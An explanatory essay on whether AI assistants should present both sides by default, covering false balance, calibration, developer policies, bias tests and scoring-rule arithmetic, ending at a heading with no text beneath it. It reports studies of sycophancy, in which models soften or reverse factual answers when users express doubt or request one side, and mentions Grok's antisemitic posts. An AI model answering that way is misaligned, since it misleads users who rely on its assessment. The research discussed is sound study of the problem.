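# Should AI advisors present both sides by default?

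## What presenting both sides means, and what the alternatives are

People use AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) to write and look things up, and increasingly to make up their minds about a symptom, a ballot measure or a claim they heard from a relative. An assistant that someone uses to form a belief or make a decision is an AI advisor. Developers commonly instruct their assistants to present several perspectives on contested questions and withhold their own view. Defenders of this practice argue that it leaves people free to judge for themselves. Critics reply that it can hide what the evidence shows or leave people without guidance they can act on.

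Suppose a user asks an assistant whether vaccines cause autism, whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and whether abortion should be legal. The assistant could answer each question in at least four ways.

| | Do vaccines cause autism? | Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Should abortion be legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both-sides answer** | Health agencies hold that vaccines do not cause autism. Some parents and politicians believe there is a link and want more research. | Opponents argue that employers will hire fewer people. Supporters argue that better pay reduces staff turnover and raises spending. | Supporters stress a woman's authority over her own body. Opponents stress the life of the unborn child. |
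| **Survey of views with their weight of support** | Nearly all researchers who have studied the question reject a link. A few dissent, and expert reviews have not borne them out. | Economists disagree. Many studies of modest rises find small losses or none; others find clear losses among teenagers and the low-paid. | Philosophers and religious traditions divide. Most Americans want abortion legal in all or most cases; a large minority does not. |
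| **Calibrated position with reasons** | No, almost certainly. Researchers in several countries have looked for a link and not found one. | A modest rise probably costs few jobs (about 75% sure). A steep rise in a low-wage region is riskier. | Yes in early pregnancy, with limits later, because moral standing grows with development. Anyone who grants an embryo full standing will conclude otherwise. |
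| **Refusal** | Please ask a doctor. | I don't discuss economic policy. | I don't discuss political topics. |

These replies are illustrations, and the position on abortion could just as easily run the other way.

A both-sides answer sets out opposing views with roughly equal space and gives no verdict. A survey covers the same views but adds a weight-of-evidence statement, which is a sentence identifying the view that most evidence or most experts support. In a calibrated position, the assistant takes a view and states how confident it is.

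Reticence means declining to state one's own view while still giving information. Both-sides answers and weighted surveys are equally reticent, while a refusal withholds the information as well as the opinion. People often defend both-sides answers by defending reticence, but reticence doesn't require them. An assistant can keep its opinions to itself and still report that almost every researcher in a field holds the same view. On vaccines, the user learns nearly the same thing from the survey as from a stated position, but on abortion the two differ, because a count of who believes what doesn't settle what the law should be.

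### Settled, open and value questions

Whether vaccines cause autism is a settled question, meaning a factual one on which the evidence strongly favours one answer. The World Health Organization's advisory committee on vaccine safety reviewed the matter several times between 2002 and 2012, and each time concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link (WHO, *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025*, 2025). In November 2025 the committee reviewed 31 major studies published since 2010 and reached the same conclusion (UN News, *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*, 2025). The idea goes back to a 1998 study in *The Lancet*. At a briefing filmed by WHO (2025), its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the study had turned out to be fraudulent and that the idea had persisted after the study was retracted.

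A settled question can still be disputed. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, a change that Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported with open contempt. By August 2026 President Trump was publicly blaming childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and had ordered changes to how children receive them. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that his health secretary's own research had not yet found evidence of a link. An assistant that sorted questions by whether prominent people disagree would class this one as contested, and an assistant that deferred to official health bodies would find that those bodies now disagree.

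Much of the public is unsure too. The health-policy research organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 66% had heard the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism. On each of the four vaccine myths in the survey, including this one, at least half of adults chose "probably true" or "probably false" over a definite answer. The form of an assistant's reply could matter most for these people.

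Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is an open question, meaning a factual one on which informed people still disagree for good reasons. Nobody can observe how many people a town's restaurants would have employed if the minimum wage had not changed. Economists estimate that number from places where it did not change, and the estimate depends on which places they choose. The answer also depends on how large the rise is and on what local employers already pay. Giving two camps equal space reflects the state of knowledge much better here than it does on vaccines. But the both-sides reply in the table leaves out the most useful thing economists could tell the user, which is that a small rise and a steep one are different cases.

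Abortion is a value question, meaning that the answer depends on what a person cares about. Two people can agree about fetal development, the medical risks and what happens where abortion is illegal, and still disagree about the moral standing of a fetus or how far the state's power should extend.

Real conversations rarely involve only one of these classes of question. Whether schools should require vaccination is a value question that rests on largely settled facts. Whether the minimum wage should go up combines an open question about jobs with a judgement about how to weigh one worker's raise against another's lost hours. Whether banning abortion reduces the number of abortions is a factual question, even though it sounds political. An advisor that treats a whole topic as one kind of question will get part of it wrong. It may hedge on known facts, or give a verdict where the answer should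 depend on the user's own values.

### Balance, neutrality and calibration

Balance depends on how much room an answer gives each view and how sympathetically it treats each one. Whether a balanced answer is also accurate depends on the facts. False balance means presenting views as more evenly supported than the evidence or expert opinion warrants, and an answer can do this without containing a false sentence. Every statement in the both-sides reply about vaccines is true, since health agencies have said the one thing and some politicians do believe the other. But the reply omits how much support each view has, and a reader who knows nothing else may well assume the support is evenly split.

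Neutrality, or not favouring any side, is harder to define. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study of political bias in chatbots, acknowledges that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted across disciplines and that many critics think true neutrality is impossible. It draws on work by Stanford researchers, who give several reasons for doubt: the text used to train models has its own biases, users' questions contain political signals, and even a moderate position is a position.

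The Stanford researchers propose approximations of neutrality. A developer can have the assistant refuse political queries, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label biased output as not neutral. The instruction to present all reasonable viewpoints depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. Including the claim that vaccines cause autism would produce false balance, while excluding it requires a judgment about the evidence. A developer therefore cannot avoid judging the evidence by asking for neutrality, though this is not a reason to reject the instruction.

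An advisor is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it makes a hundred claims with 75% confidence in each, about seventy-five should turn out to be true. Calibration therefore has to be judged from a track record rather than a single answer. A calibrated position is a view whose stated confidence matches how often views held with that confidence turn out to be right. On an open question, the calibrated reply may be only "a little more likely than not", and an advisor that sounds surer than that is miscalibrated even if its view later proves correct.

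Calibration fits value questions badly. No future event will show whether abortion should have been legal, so a stated confidence can't be checked. The abortion position in the table is useful to a reader because it includes a reason and the premise that, if rejected, would reverse it, but strictly speaking, only the factual claims it rests on can be calibrated. So the case for having an AI advisor take a position is strongest on questions where someone can eventually find out whether it was right.

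### Why the default matters

A default is what an assistant does when neither the developer nor the user has given it a more specific instruction. Developers can write rules for known topics such as abortion or vaccines, but they have to rely on the default for disputes that haven't started yet and personal questions they didn't anticipate. The default also affects very large numbers of people in the same way. Readers of a newspaper columnist who misjudges an issue can turn to others who judged it differently, but if a popular assistant habitually leaves out the weight of the evidence, everyone who asks gets the same omission, and many will not look further. Brookings cites research showing that people click on fewer links when an AI-generated summary appears above their search results.

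About half of American adults (49%) had used a chatbot by mid-2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures reported in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026).

Health is a common reason for using AI chatbots. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing a symptom, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and 5% find it of little or no help. In KFF's poll, 20% of adults reported asking AI tools for health advice at least weekly.

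Fewer people use AI for politics. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. Ahead of the midterm elections, 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for, numbers that AP-NORC describes as "few". Still, 10% of the roughly 270 million adults in the US is about 27 million people, enough to matter in close races if even a small part of them follow what they read.

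A broader question gives a higher figure. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. The surveys used different questions and covered different periods, so the gap between health and politics is only approximate. Still, it suggests that an assistant's default applies to many questions about symptoms and treatments, which often have a correct answer, and that a policy designed with elections in mind will affect many conversations about other subjects.

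### What could go wrong, in either direction

In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 US adults, 63% said it was extremely or very important that information provide more than one viewpoint, and 56% that it not include opinions. A both-sides answer meets both wishes. But 71% wanted an explanation of how the information was gathered, which a both-sides answer can easily omit.

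Presenting both sides by default may mislead people about the evidence. A reader who sees two views side by side at equal length may infer that they have equal support, which is wrong on a settled question.

Another concern is that presenting both sides disengages people. Someone who comes away with strong considerations for and against the same option, a state psychologists call ambivalence, may put off the decision or drop it. They could end up not voting, for example, or missing a medical appointment. KFF found that 45% of parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines for their children gave mixed and mostly uncertain answers when asked about four vaccine myths, and its analysts suggest that confusion may partly drive those parents' choices. The poll can't show that the uncertainty came before the choices, and KFF didn't ask where it came from. But an answer that leaves a parent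 undecided can have the same result as one that argues against the vaccine, because a child whose parent does nothing stays unvaccinated.

The opposite policy, letting an AI give its opinions, is also risky because the AI may sway its users. Brookings points to research in which chatbots shifted people's views through personalised conversation. If one assistant nudges millions of voters the same way, that is harmful even if its view is sensible. Many people already seem to share this concern, since 63% of the adults in Verasight's survey were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

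An assistant that takes positions will also sometimes be confidently wrong, and a user who came for advice may not know enough to notice. KFF found that 35% of adults who consult AI about health every week think it definitely or probably true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never do. The link remained after KFF controlled for age, education, race and party. This correlation could arise because chatbots misinformed some of these people, or because people who already distrust doctors are more likely to ask a chatbot.

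Just before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. These two failures need different remedies. An assistant can stop recommending candidates by becoming more reticent, but a voter with the wrong facts about how to vote needs the right ones, and a second point of view would not help.

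## What AI developers instruct and how their models answer

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains its models to follow a published set of rules called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) sorts questions by kind and prescribes a different treatment for each. The example questions in this table are OpenAI's, some shortened.

| Kind of question | Example | What the model should do by default |
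|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the Earth flat? | Rely on good sources and stress the best-supported position |
| Moral | Should euthanasia be legal? | Describe laws, social norms and cultural views; take no stance |
| Fundamental human rights | Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that it is wrong |
| Several serious views | Should taxes be increased on the wealthy? | Give the strongest case for each view, with space in proportion to its support |
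| No serious opposing view | Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | Answer yes, without hedging |
| Request for one side | Argue that cities should cap buildings at three storeys | Write the argument |

In the fourth row, OpenAI tells the model to give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. Following this rule means surveying the views and showing how much support each has. An answer that gives both sides equal space would break the rule whenever one view is much better supported than the other. But acceptance and evidence can differ, as they do for the claim that vaccines cause autism, and OpenAI doesn't say which should count more.

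The sample answers are also less strict than the rule. In the approved reply on taxing the wealthy, one paragraph covers revenue and fairness, and another of similar length covers lost investment and capital flight. The reply ends with the statement that tax rates involve revenue, economic effects and values. It gives no estimate of how much money such taxes raise or how many rich people move to avoid them, although both are factual questions that economists study. A model trained on this example could easily learn to give each side equal space.

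OpenAI applies the same approach to private decisions, for example when a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved answer describes the merits of each and ends with the advice that adoption suits someone who wants to give a dog a home, while a breeder suits someone who needs particular traits. OpenAI marks an answer that recommends adoption on ethical grounds as a violation, because its moralising tone might alienate people with good reasons to choose a breeder. The approved answer is more useful than the one on taxes because the user learns which facts about their own life should decide the matter.

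### Where OpenAI's rules require a verdict

OpenAI calls false balance "false neutrality". It instructs its model to answer directly when there is no valid opposing perspective, "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". Its example, about tall athletes, offers little guidance because the subject isn't controversial. A question about vaccines and autism would have been harder, and OpenAI's instruction to use reliable sources doesn't fully resolve that case now that official health bodies disagree.

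OpenAI's separate rule on honesty may be more useful here. By default, OpenAI forbids its models to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth, which it calls lying by omission. A both-sides reply on vaccines and autism would arguably break this rule if the model deliberately left out how strongly the evidence favors one side.

OpenAI wants its models to be reticent so that users can form their own opinions, which it calls a core part of human autonomy. The model may not steer users towards an agenda of its own. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes the aim on political, cultural and ideological topics as helping people explore multiple perspectives instead of offering a single answer. OpenAI still expects the model to discuss polarising topics, and its Model Spec calls refusing to do so "itself a form of agenda", because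 refusal favours whatever view already prevails.

These are all defaults, and users and developers can change most of them. In one example, a company builds a product on OpenAI's model and instructs the model to speak as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks what the assistant believes, OpenAI wants it to argue against affirmative action, while acknowledging that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI gives users more protection in ChatGPT itself than in other companies' apps built on the same model. Outside developers who customise ChatGPT must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

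OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a later update to the document, on 18 August 2026, that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for balance because many questions about settled science already assume an answer. Someone who asks which vaccine ingredient causes autism needs to hear that none does, and a list of views on different ingredients would imply that one of them does.

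OpenAI made a larger revision on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company reorganised its guidance around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The guidance describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By that standard, an answer can fail users if it leaves them unable to choose or if it chooses for them.

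In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. He also complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The example about tall athletes is also too clear-cut to help with difficult cases.

### Anthropic, other developers and the US government

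Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies less on such rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its model to have, and compares Claude to someone with good personal values who is also extremely good at their job. Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political and moral questions and not volunteer its opinions. Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly, even when some users won't welcome it.

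Under both companies' written policies, the model should give a verdict on a settled question rather than present both sides, and should withhold its opinion mainly on questions of value. The policies differ on what the model may say about itself. In one reply on affirmative action that OpenAI approves, the assistant says it has no opinions on the matter, whereas Anthropic lets Claude decline to share a view without denying that it has one.

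Other developers have made shorter statements. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. In July 2025 one of them included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages.

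The US government has also begun to set conditions. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that requires language models bought by federal agencies to meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order explains the second, ideological neutrality, partly by example, naming diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

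The order applies only to federal purchases, but a developer that wants government customers has a reason to adjust the model it sells to everyone. The two principles can also conflict. A truthful answer on vaccines and autism contradicts the president's public statements, so officials who judged neutrality by how far an answer is from each political camp could find it biased.

In November 2025, as the administration intensified its campaign, Anthropic publicised a test of Claude's political neutrality. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats the effort as an accommodation to political demands and cites a training instruction about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The timing fits that reading, but it doesn't show whether the answers became less accurate. That would require comparing the same model's answers before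 and after the change.

### How developers and journalists measure balance

Written rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests of how closely models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Tests of political balance are narrower and differ in what they count.

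Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask for an essay on why voter identification laws protect elections, and its partner for an essay on why they keep eligible people from voting. The model answers each prompt separately, and a second AI model judges whether the two answers engage with the requests equally well. If one side gets a polished essay and the other gets three hedged paragraphs, the pair fails. The model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

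The test contains 1,350 such pairs, and Anthropic released the method for others to use, according to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*. The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. The comparison also included OpenAI's GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4. A model can get a perfect score without ever presenting both sides, by writing two equally good one-sided essays. Anthropic therefore recorded separately how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

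OpenAI published a different test in October 2025. Its researchers wrote questions on the same topics in wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and a grader checked each answer for specific faults. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, these include presenting political opinions as the model's own, amplifying the user's emotional language and covering only one side of a contested topic. The article also criticizes OpenAI for never defining "bias".

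OpenAI's test penalises some answers that Anthropic's would accept. Anthropic's test compares pairs of answers, so it rewards a model for matching an angry conservative's tone and an angry liberal's tone equally well. OpenAI's criteria count the matched tone as a fault in both answers.

The Washington Post used a more direct measure in a test published on 24 June 2026, which checked whether each answer presented both sides. Gemini did so in more than 90% of its answers, while the model behind ChatGPT seldom did. The gap is striking because OpenAI's published rules favour several perspectives on contested topics. ChatGPT may have broken those rules by taking sides on value questions, or it may have given verdicts on questions that have an answer.

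### Why the tests can disagree

The choice of grader affects the result. Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts to check the verdicts of its own Claude grader. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. When Anthropic staff read the answers by hand, they found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one seemed helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked, which the Claude grader counted as unequal treatment.

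The graders also worked differently. Claude's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to possible verdicts, while GPT-5's came from the verdict it wrote, because its probabilities were not available. Anthropic notes that it could not perfectly match the pass threshold between them. Given this much uncertainty in the grading, the three-point difference between Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a weak basis for ranking them.

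Results depend at least as much on the prompt. Requests for persuasive essays test whether a model will help both sides equally, while a plain question tests what it does when the user hasn't asked it to argue a side. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Results also depend on the product. The same model may answer differently in a consumer app, where the developer adds a system prompt, than when a researcher accesses it directly.

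A more serious limit is that tests comparing the treatment of left and right can miss false balance, because they do not check either answer against the evidence. A model that gave everyone the both-sides reply on vaccines and autism would score very well on political symmetry, since it would treat all users identically and express no opinion. A model that replied "No, almost certainly" could look one-sided if the grader treated the topic as a political dispute. To detect false balance, researchers have to start from questions with known answers.

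### Whether models retreat on settled science

Cheon (2026) did start from known answers. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, published that July, tested whether a user's doubts push a model into treating settled science as a debate. The suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to what the user seems to want. A sycophantic model might give a firm answer to a neutral question about climate change but tell a sceptic that scientists have different views.

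Cheon tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some test items were established findings that the model should assert, and others were myths, phrased as the user's own claim, that it should correct. Each item came in five wordings. Cheon also varied what the user revealed about themselves: nothing, concern about the issue, mild scepticism or strong scepticism. The paper gives a total of 135,000 responses, but the breakdown printed beside that figure multiplies out to 202,500.

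An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for false balance and for fidelity to the scientific consensus. False balance scores stayed near 0 and fidelity scores near 3, however sceptical the user was. Cheon also counted phrases that assert the consensus, phrases that hedge and phrases typical of false balance, because such a coarse scale could hide small shifts.

On climate change, Llama asserted the consensus more often when the user was strongly sceptical. Its rate of phrases asserting the consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, with no significant rise in hedging or false balance. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 while its tone softened, and Mistral's rate hardly changed (0.002). Expressions of concern had almost no effect on any of the models, so Llama and Qwen were responding to scepticism in particular rather than to strong feelings in general.

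Counting phrases is a crude measure of position, because an answer can add "scientists agree" without becoming clearer. Cheon therefore showed a separate judge pairs of Llama's answers to the same item, one written for a neutral user and one for a sceptic, and asked which asserted the consensus more strongly. The judge picked the answer to the sceptic in 63.6% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance, which suggests a real but moderate shift in position.

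To explain why the models differed, Cheon examined their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A simple classifier trained on these numbers could tell strongly sceptical prompts from neutral ones every time in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral held steady because it largely fails to represent the user's scepticism, and calls this accidental robustness. This is plausible but a little too strong, since 72% is well above chance. Cheon also tried to show cause and effect by inserting Llama's activations from a neutral prompt into its processing of a sceptical one, but the result was inconclusive.

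The reassuring result on climate only partly held for vaccines. When a sceptical user repeated a climate myth, Llama's rate of consensus assertions rose by 0.133, but with a vaccine myth it fell by 0.050. Llama's correction of vaccine myths was therefore weaker for the people most likely to need it, a problem that a developer who tested it only on climate change would have missed. Qwen showed no comparable change between the two subjects when it stated established facts.

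The results differed again in longer conversations. Cheon had a simulated user grow more sceptical about climate change over five turns, ending in openly conspiratorial claims. Llama's average assertiveness score fell only from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of established fact weakened by 0.38 while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen weakened by 0.22 overall. Mistral, whose assertiveness had not changed when a single message expressed scepticism, became more assertive. These figures rest on a modest number of items, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

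The study is good evidence that a user's doubt doesn't automatically lead a model to give false balance. But the three models are far smaller than those behind today's popular assistants, and Cheon leaves open whether larger, closed models behave the same way. The experiment also didn't test a standing instruction to present several perspectives, which could produce false balance without any pressure from the user.

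### When the user asks for one side

People reveal their opinions to an assistant, and they also ask it to support those opinions. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases*, compared the two situations in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and ran each prompt ten times. In every prompt, the user stated a belief and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. In half of them, the user also told the model to focus on evidence that either supported or challenged the belief.

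A user's stated belief alone had little effect on the models' answers, which agreed with it between 43% and 57% of the time, depending on the topic. A model that ignored the belief would agree 50% of the time, because the researchers had paired every claim with its opposite. On four topics, including climate change, the answers showed a small but statistically significant tilt towards the user, though ten runs of the same prompt do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

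Explicit instructions had a much larger effect. The models answered in the requested direction between 63% and 84% of the time, again against a baseline of 50%. The effect also appeared on factual questions, with rates of 63% for whether DNA carries genetic information, 68% for whether gravity makes objects fall and 75% for whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees.

Suppose a model follows the instruction in a share *f* of cases and otherwise answers from the facts. Half of the instructions agree with the truth, so the rate of compliance is 0.5 + 0.5*f*. A rate of 75% gives *f* = 0.5. The model would then answer falsely in half of the cases where the instruction contradicts the truth, so a quarter of all its answers on triangles would be wrong.

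That estimate is probably too harsh. Some of the models justified their answers about triangles with spherical geometry, where the angles add up to more than 180 degrees. A request to focus on evidence against a view also resembles a debating exercise, which OpenAI instructs its models to accept. The harm comes when the user mistakes the result for the assistant's own assessment. A parent who asks only for evidence that vaccines are dangerous, and then asks whether they are, may get a "yes" based more on the first request than on the research.

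The effect varied widely between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the requested direction 59% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 84%. When users only stated a belief, Gemini also declined to choose between yes and no more often than any other model, in 7.6% of its answers, compared with 0.1% for Claude and 2.2% for GPT-5 Nano. The three open models always chose. Since every prompt demanded a yes or no, these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would volunteer both sides in ordinary use. But they show that a model can decline to choose unusually often and still be unusually easy to push toward the answer a user requests. Having models reason more before answering made no consistent difference.

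## How much information a balanced answer carries

When an assistant declines to choose between two views, its user still believes one of them to some degree. If the truth later comes out, anyone can score that belief. The usual method comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to grade forecasters who gave a percentage chance of rain, using a score they could not improve by stating a probability they didn't believe. He called that habit "hedging" or "playing the system".

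The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a claim a 70% chance of being true scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false. In scoring rain forecasts, Brier added the squared errors for rain and no rain, so his scores are twice as large as the ones used here.

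Suppose a claim has a 95% probability of being true, meaning that about 95 of every 100 claims like it turn out to be true. We can measure a reader's error as the squared difference between the probability they give the claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A reader who hears "95%" and believes it has an error of 0.0025 if the claim is true and 0.9025 if it is false, so their expected error is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475. If a both-sides answer leaves another reader at 50%, that reader's error is 0.25 whether the claim is true or false, more than five times the first reader's expected error.

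More generally, if the true probability is *p* and the reader believes *q*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the claim, which no advisor can reduce without better evidence. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the error added by believing the wrong probability. In the example, the first term is 0.0475 for both readers, and the second adds 0.45² = 0.2025 for the reader at 50/50.

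Because of that second term, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give an example of a rule that looks reasonable but lacks this property: scoring by the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. On a claim with an 80% chance of being true, an honest "80%" then has an expected error of 0.32, while a false "100%" has only 0.20, so a developer who graded an advisor this way would reward overconfidence.

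### Why calibration is not enough

An advisor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose half the claims users ask about are true, and an advisor gives each a 50% chance of being true. Its confidence matches its record, but users can't tell from its answers which claims to believe.

*Calibration in Context* (2026) separates the two qualities by writing the expected score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts tell likely claims from unlikely ones. The advisor that always says 50% has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its score equals the uncertainty, 0.25. If another advisor gives half of the claims 95% and the rest 5%, and claims in each group turn out true at those rates, its discrimination is 0.2025 and its score falls to 0.0475.

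Even an advisor that knows nothing about a particular claim can often do better than 50/50 by using the base rate. In Brier's sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, compared with 0.50 for saying "50%" and 0.19 for the meteorologists' actual forecasts. If only one in ten rumoured cures works, a reader who knows only that has an expected loss of 0.09 on the next one. A both-sides answer that moves the reader to 50/50 raises the expected loss to 0.25.

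### When 50/50 is the better answer

An advisor that overstates its confidence can do more harm than one that takes no position. The reader is better off with whichever belief is closer to the true probability, *p*. If the advisor states a confidence *q* above 0.5, the reader is better off believing it than believing 50/50 only if *p* is greater than the midpoint, (*q* + 0.5)/2.

| Stated confidence | Share of such claims that must be true to beat 50/50 | Overconfidence the reader can afford |
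|---|---|---|
| 60% | more than 55% | 5 points |
| 75% | more than 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 95% | more than 72.5% | 22.5 points |
| 100% | more than 75% | 25 points |

The same thresholds apply to an advisor's whole record. If the advisor gives each of a thousand claims a 95% probability and more than 725 are true, its readers do better on average than if they had stayed at 50/50.

That standard is easy to meet on settled questions. An advisor that says "95%" and is right 80% of the time is badly calibrated, but its readers' expected loss is 0.1825, still below 0.25. On an open question, where the true probability might be 60%, the same "95%" gives an expected loss of 0.3625, and the reader would have been better off undecided. How often AI advisors meet the standard depends on how well calibrated they are, which is a question for the experiments on AI systems that take positions.

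The thresholds also depend on how heavily the score penalises confident mistakes. Gneiting and Raftery describe another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Under this rule, a stated 95% beats 50/50 only if *p* is above about 0.78. A stated 100% beats 50/50 only if every such claim is true, because a single failure brings an infinite loss. Someone choosing a medical treatment might reasonably prefer this harsher rule.

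All of these comparisons make the simplifying assumption that a both-sides answer moves the reader to 50/50. In practice, readers bring their own beliefs and may find one side's arguments better. If balance did move everyone to 50/50, it would harm well-informed readers and help those who were badly wrong. On the claim with *p* = 0.95, a reader who starts out 90% sure has an expected loss of 0.05, which would rise to 0.25. A reader who starts out thinking the claim has only a 20% chance has an expected loss of 0.61, which would fall to 0.25. Only experiments on readers can show how far they really move.

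The calculation also assumes that a reader who hears "95%" believes it. A reader who distrusts the assistant and moves only to 70% has an expected loss of 0.11, which is higher than the 0.0475 from believing it but less than half the loss at 50/50.

### A model of balanced reporting

People with money at stake can pay to create a second side for an advisor to report. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) presents a mathematical model of how this affects what the public learns.

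In the model, a question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, which are equally likely at the start. A large group of experts studies it. With probability 2γ − 1 they all reach the correct answer, and otherwise they split evenly. A randomly chosen expert is therefore right with probability γ, which measures how readily science can resolve the question. At γ = 0.95, the experts agree nine times out of ten.

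Two parties want the public to believe different answers, whatever the truth is. They see where the experts stand, and each decides whether to pay for an expert advocate. A journalist then asks one random expert for an opinion and asks the opposing party for a reply. If that party has an advocate, the journalist reports both opinions without showing which one came from the random expert. Otherwise, the journalist reports only the random expert's opinion.

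Finally, a voter reads the report and chooses a policy between 0 and 1. The voter's loss is the squared distance between the policy and the true answer, as in the Brier score, so the best policy equals the probability that the answer is 1. The expected loss depends on what the reporting reveals.

| What the voter learns | Expected loss | At γ = 0.95 | At γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sides, every time | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
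| The opinion of one random expert | γ(1 − γ) | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| The full distribution of expert opinion | (1 − γ)/2 | 0.025 | 0.20 |

The last row is easy to check. At γ = 0.95, the voter loses nothing in the 90% of cases where the experts agree and 0.25 in the 10% where they split, an average of 0.025. A voter who always hears two sides loses ten times as much. At γ = 0.6, the experts agree only a fifth of the time, and even a voter who knew every expert's opinion would do only slightly better than one who always heard two sides. False balance therefore adds much more to the voter's loss on questions that science usually settles than on questions it usually leaves open.

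### When two sides inform and when they do not

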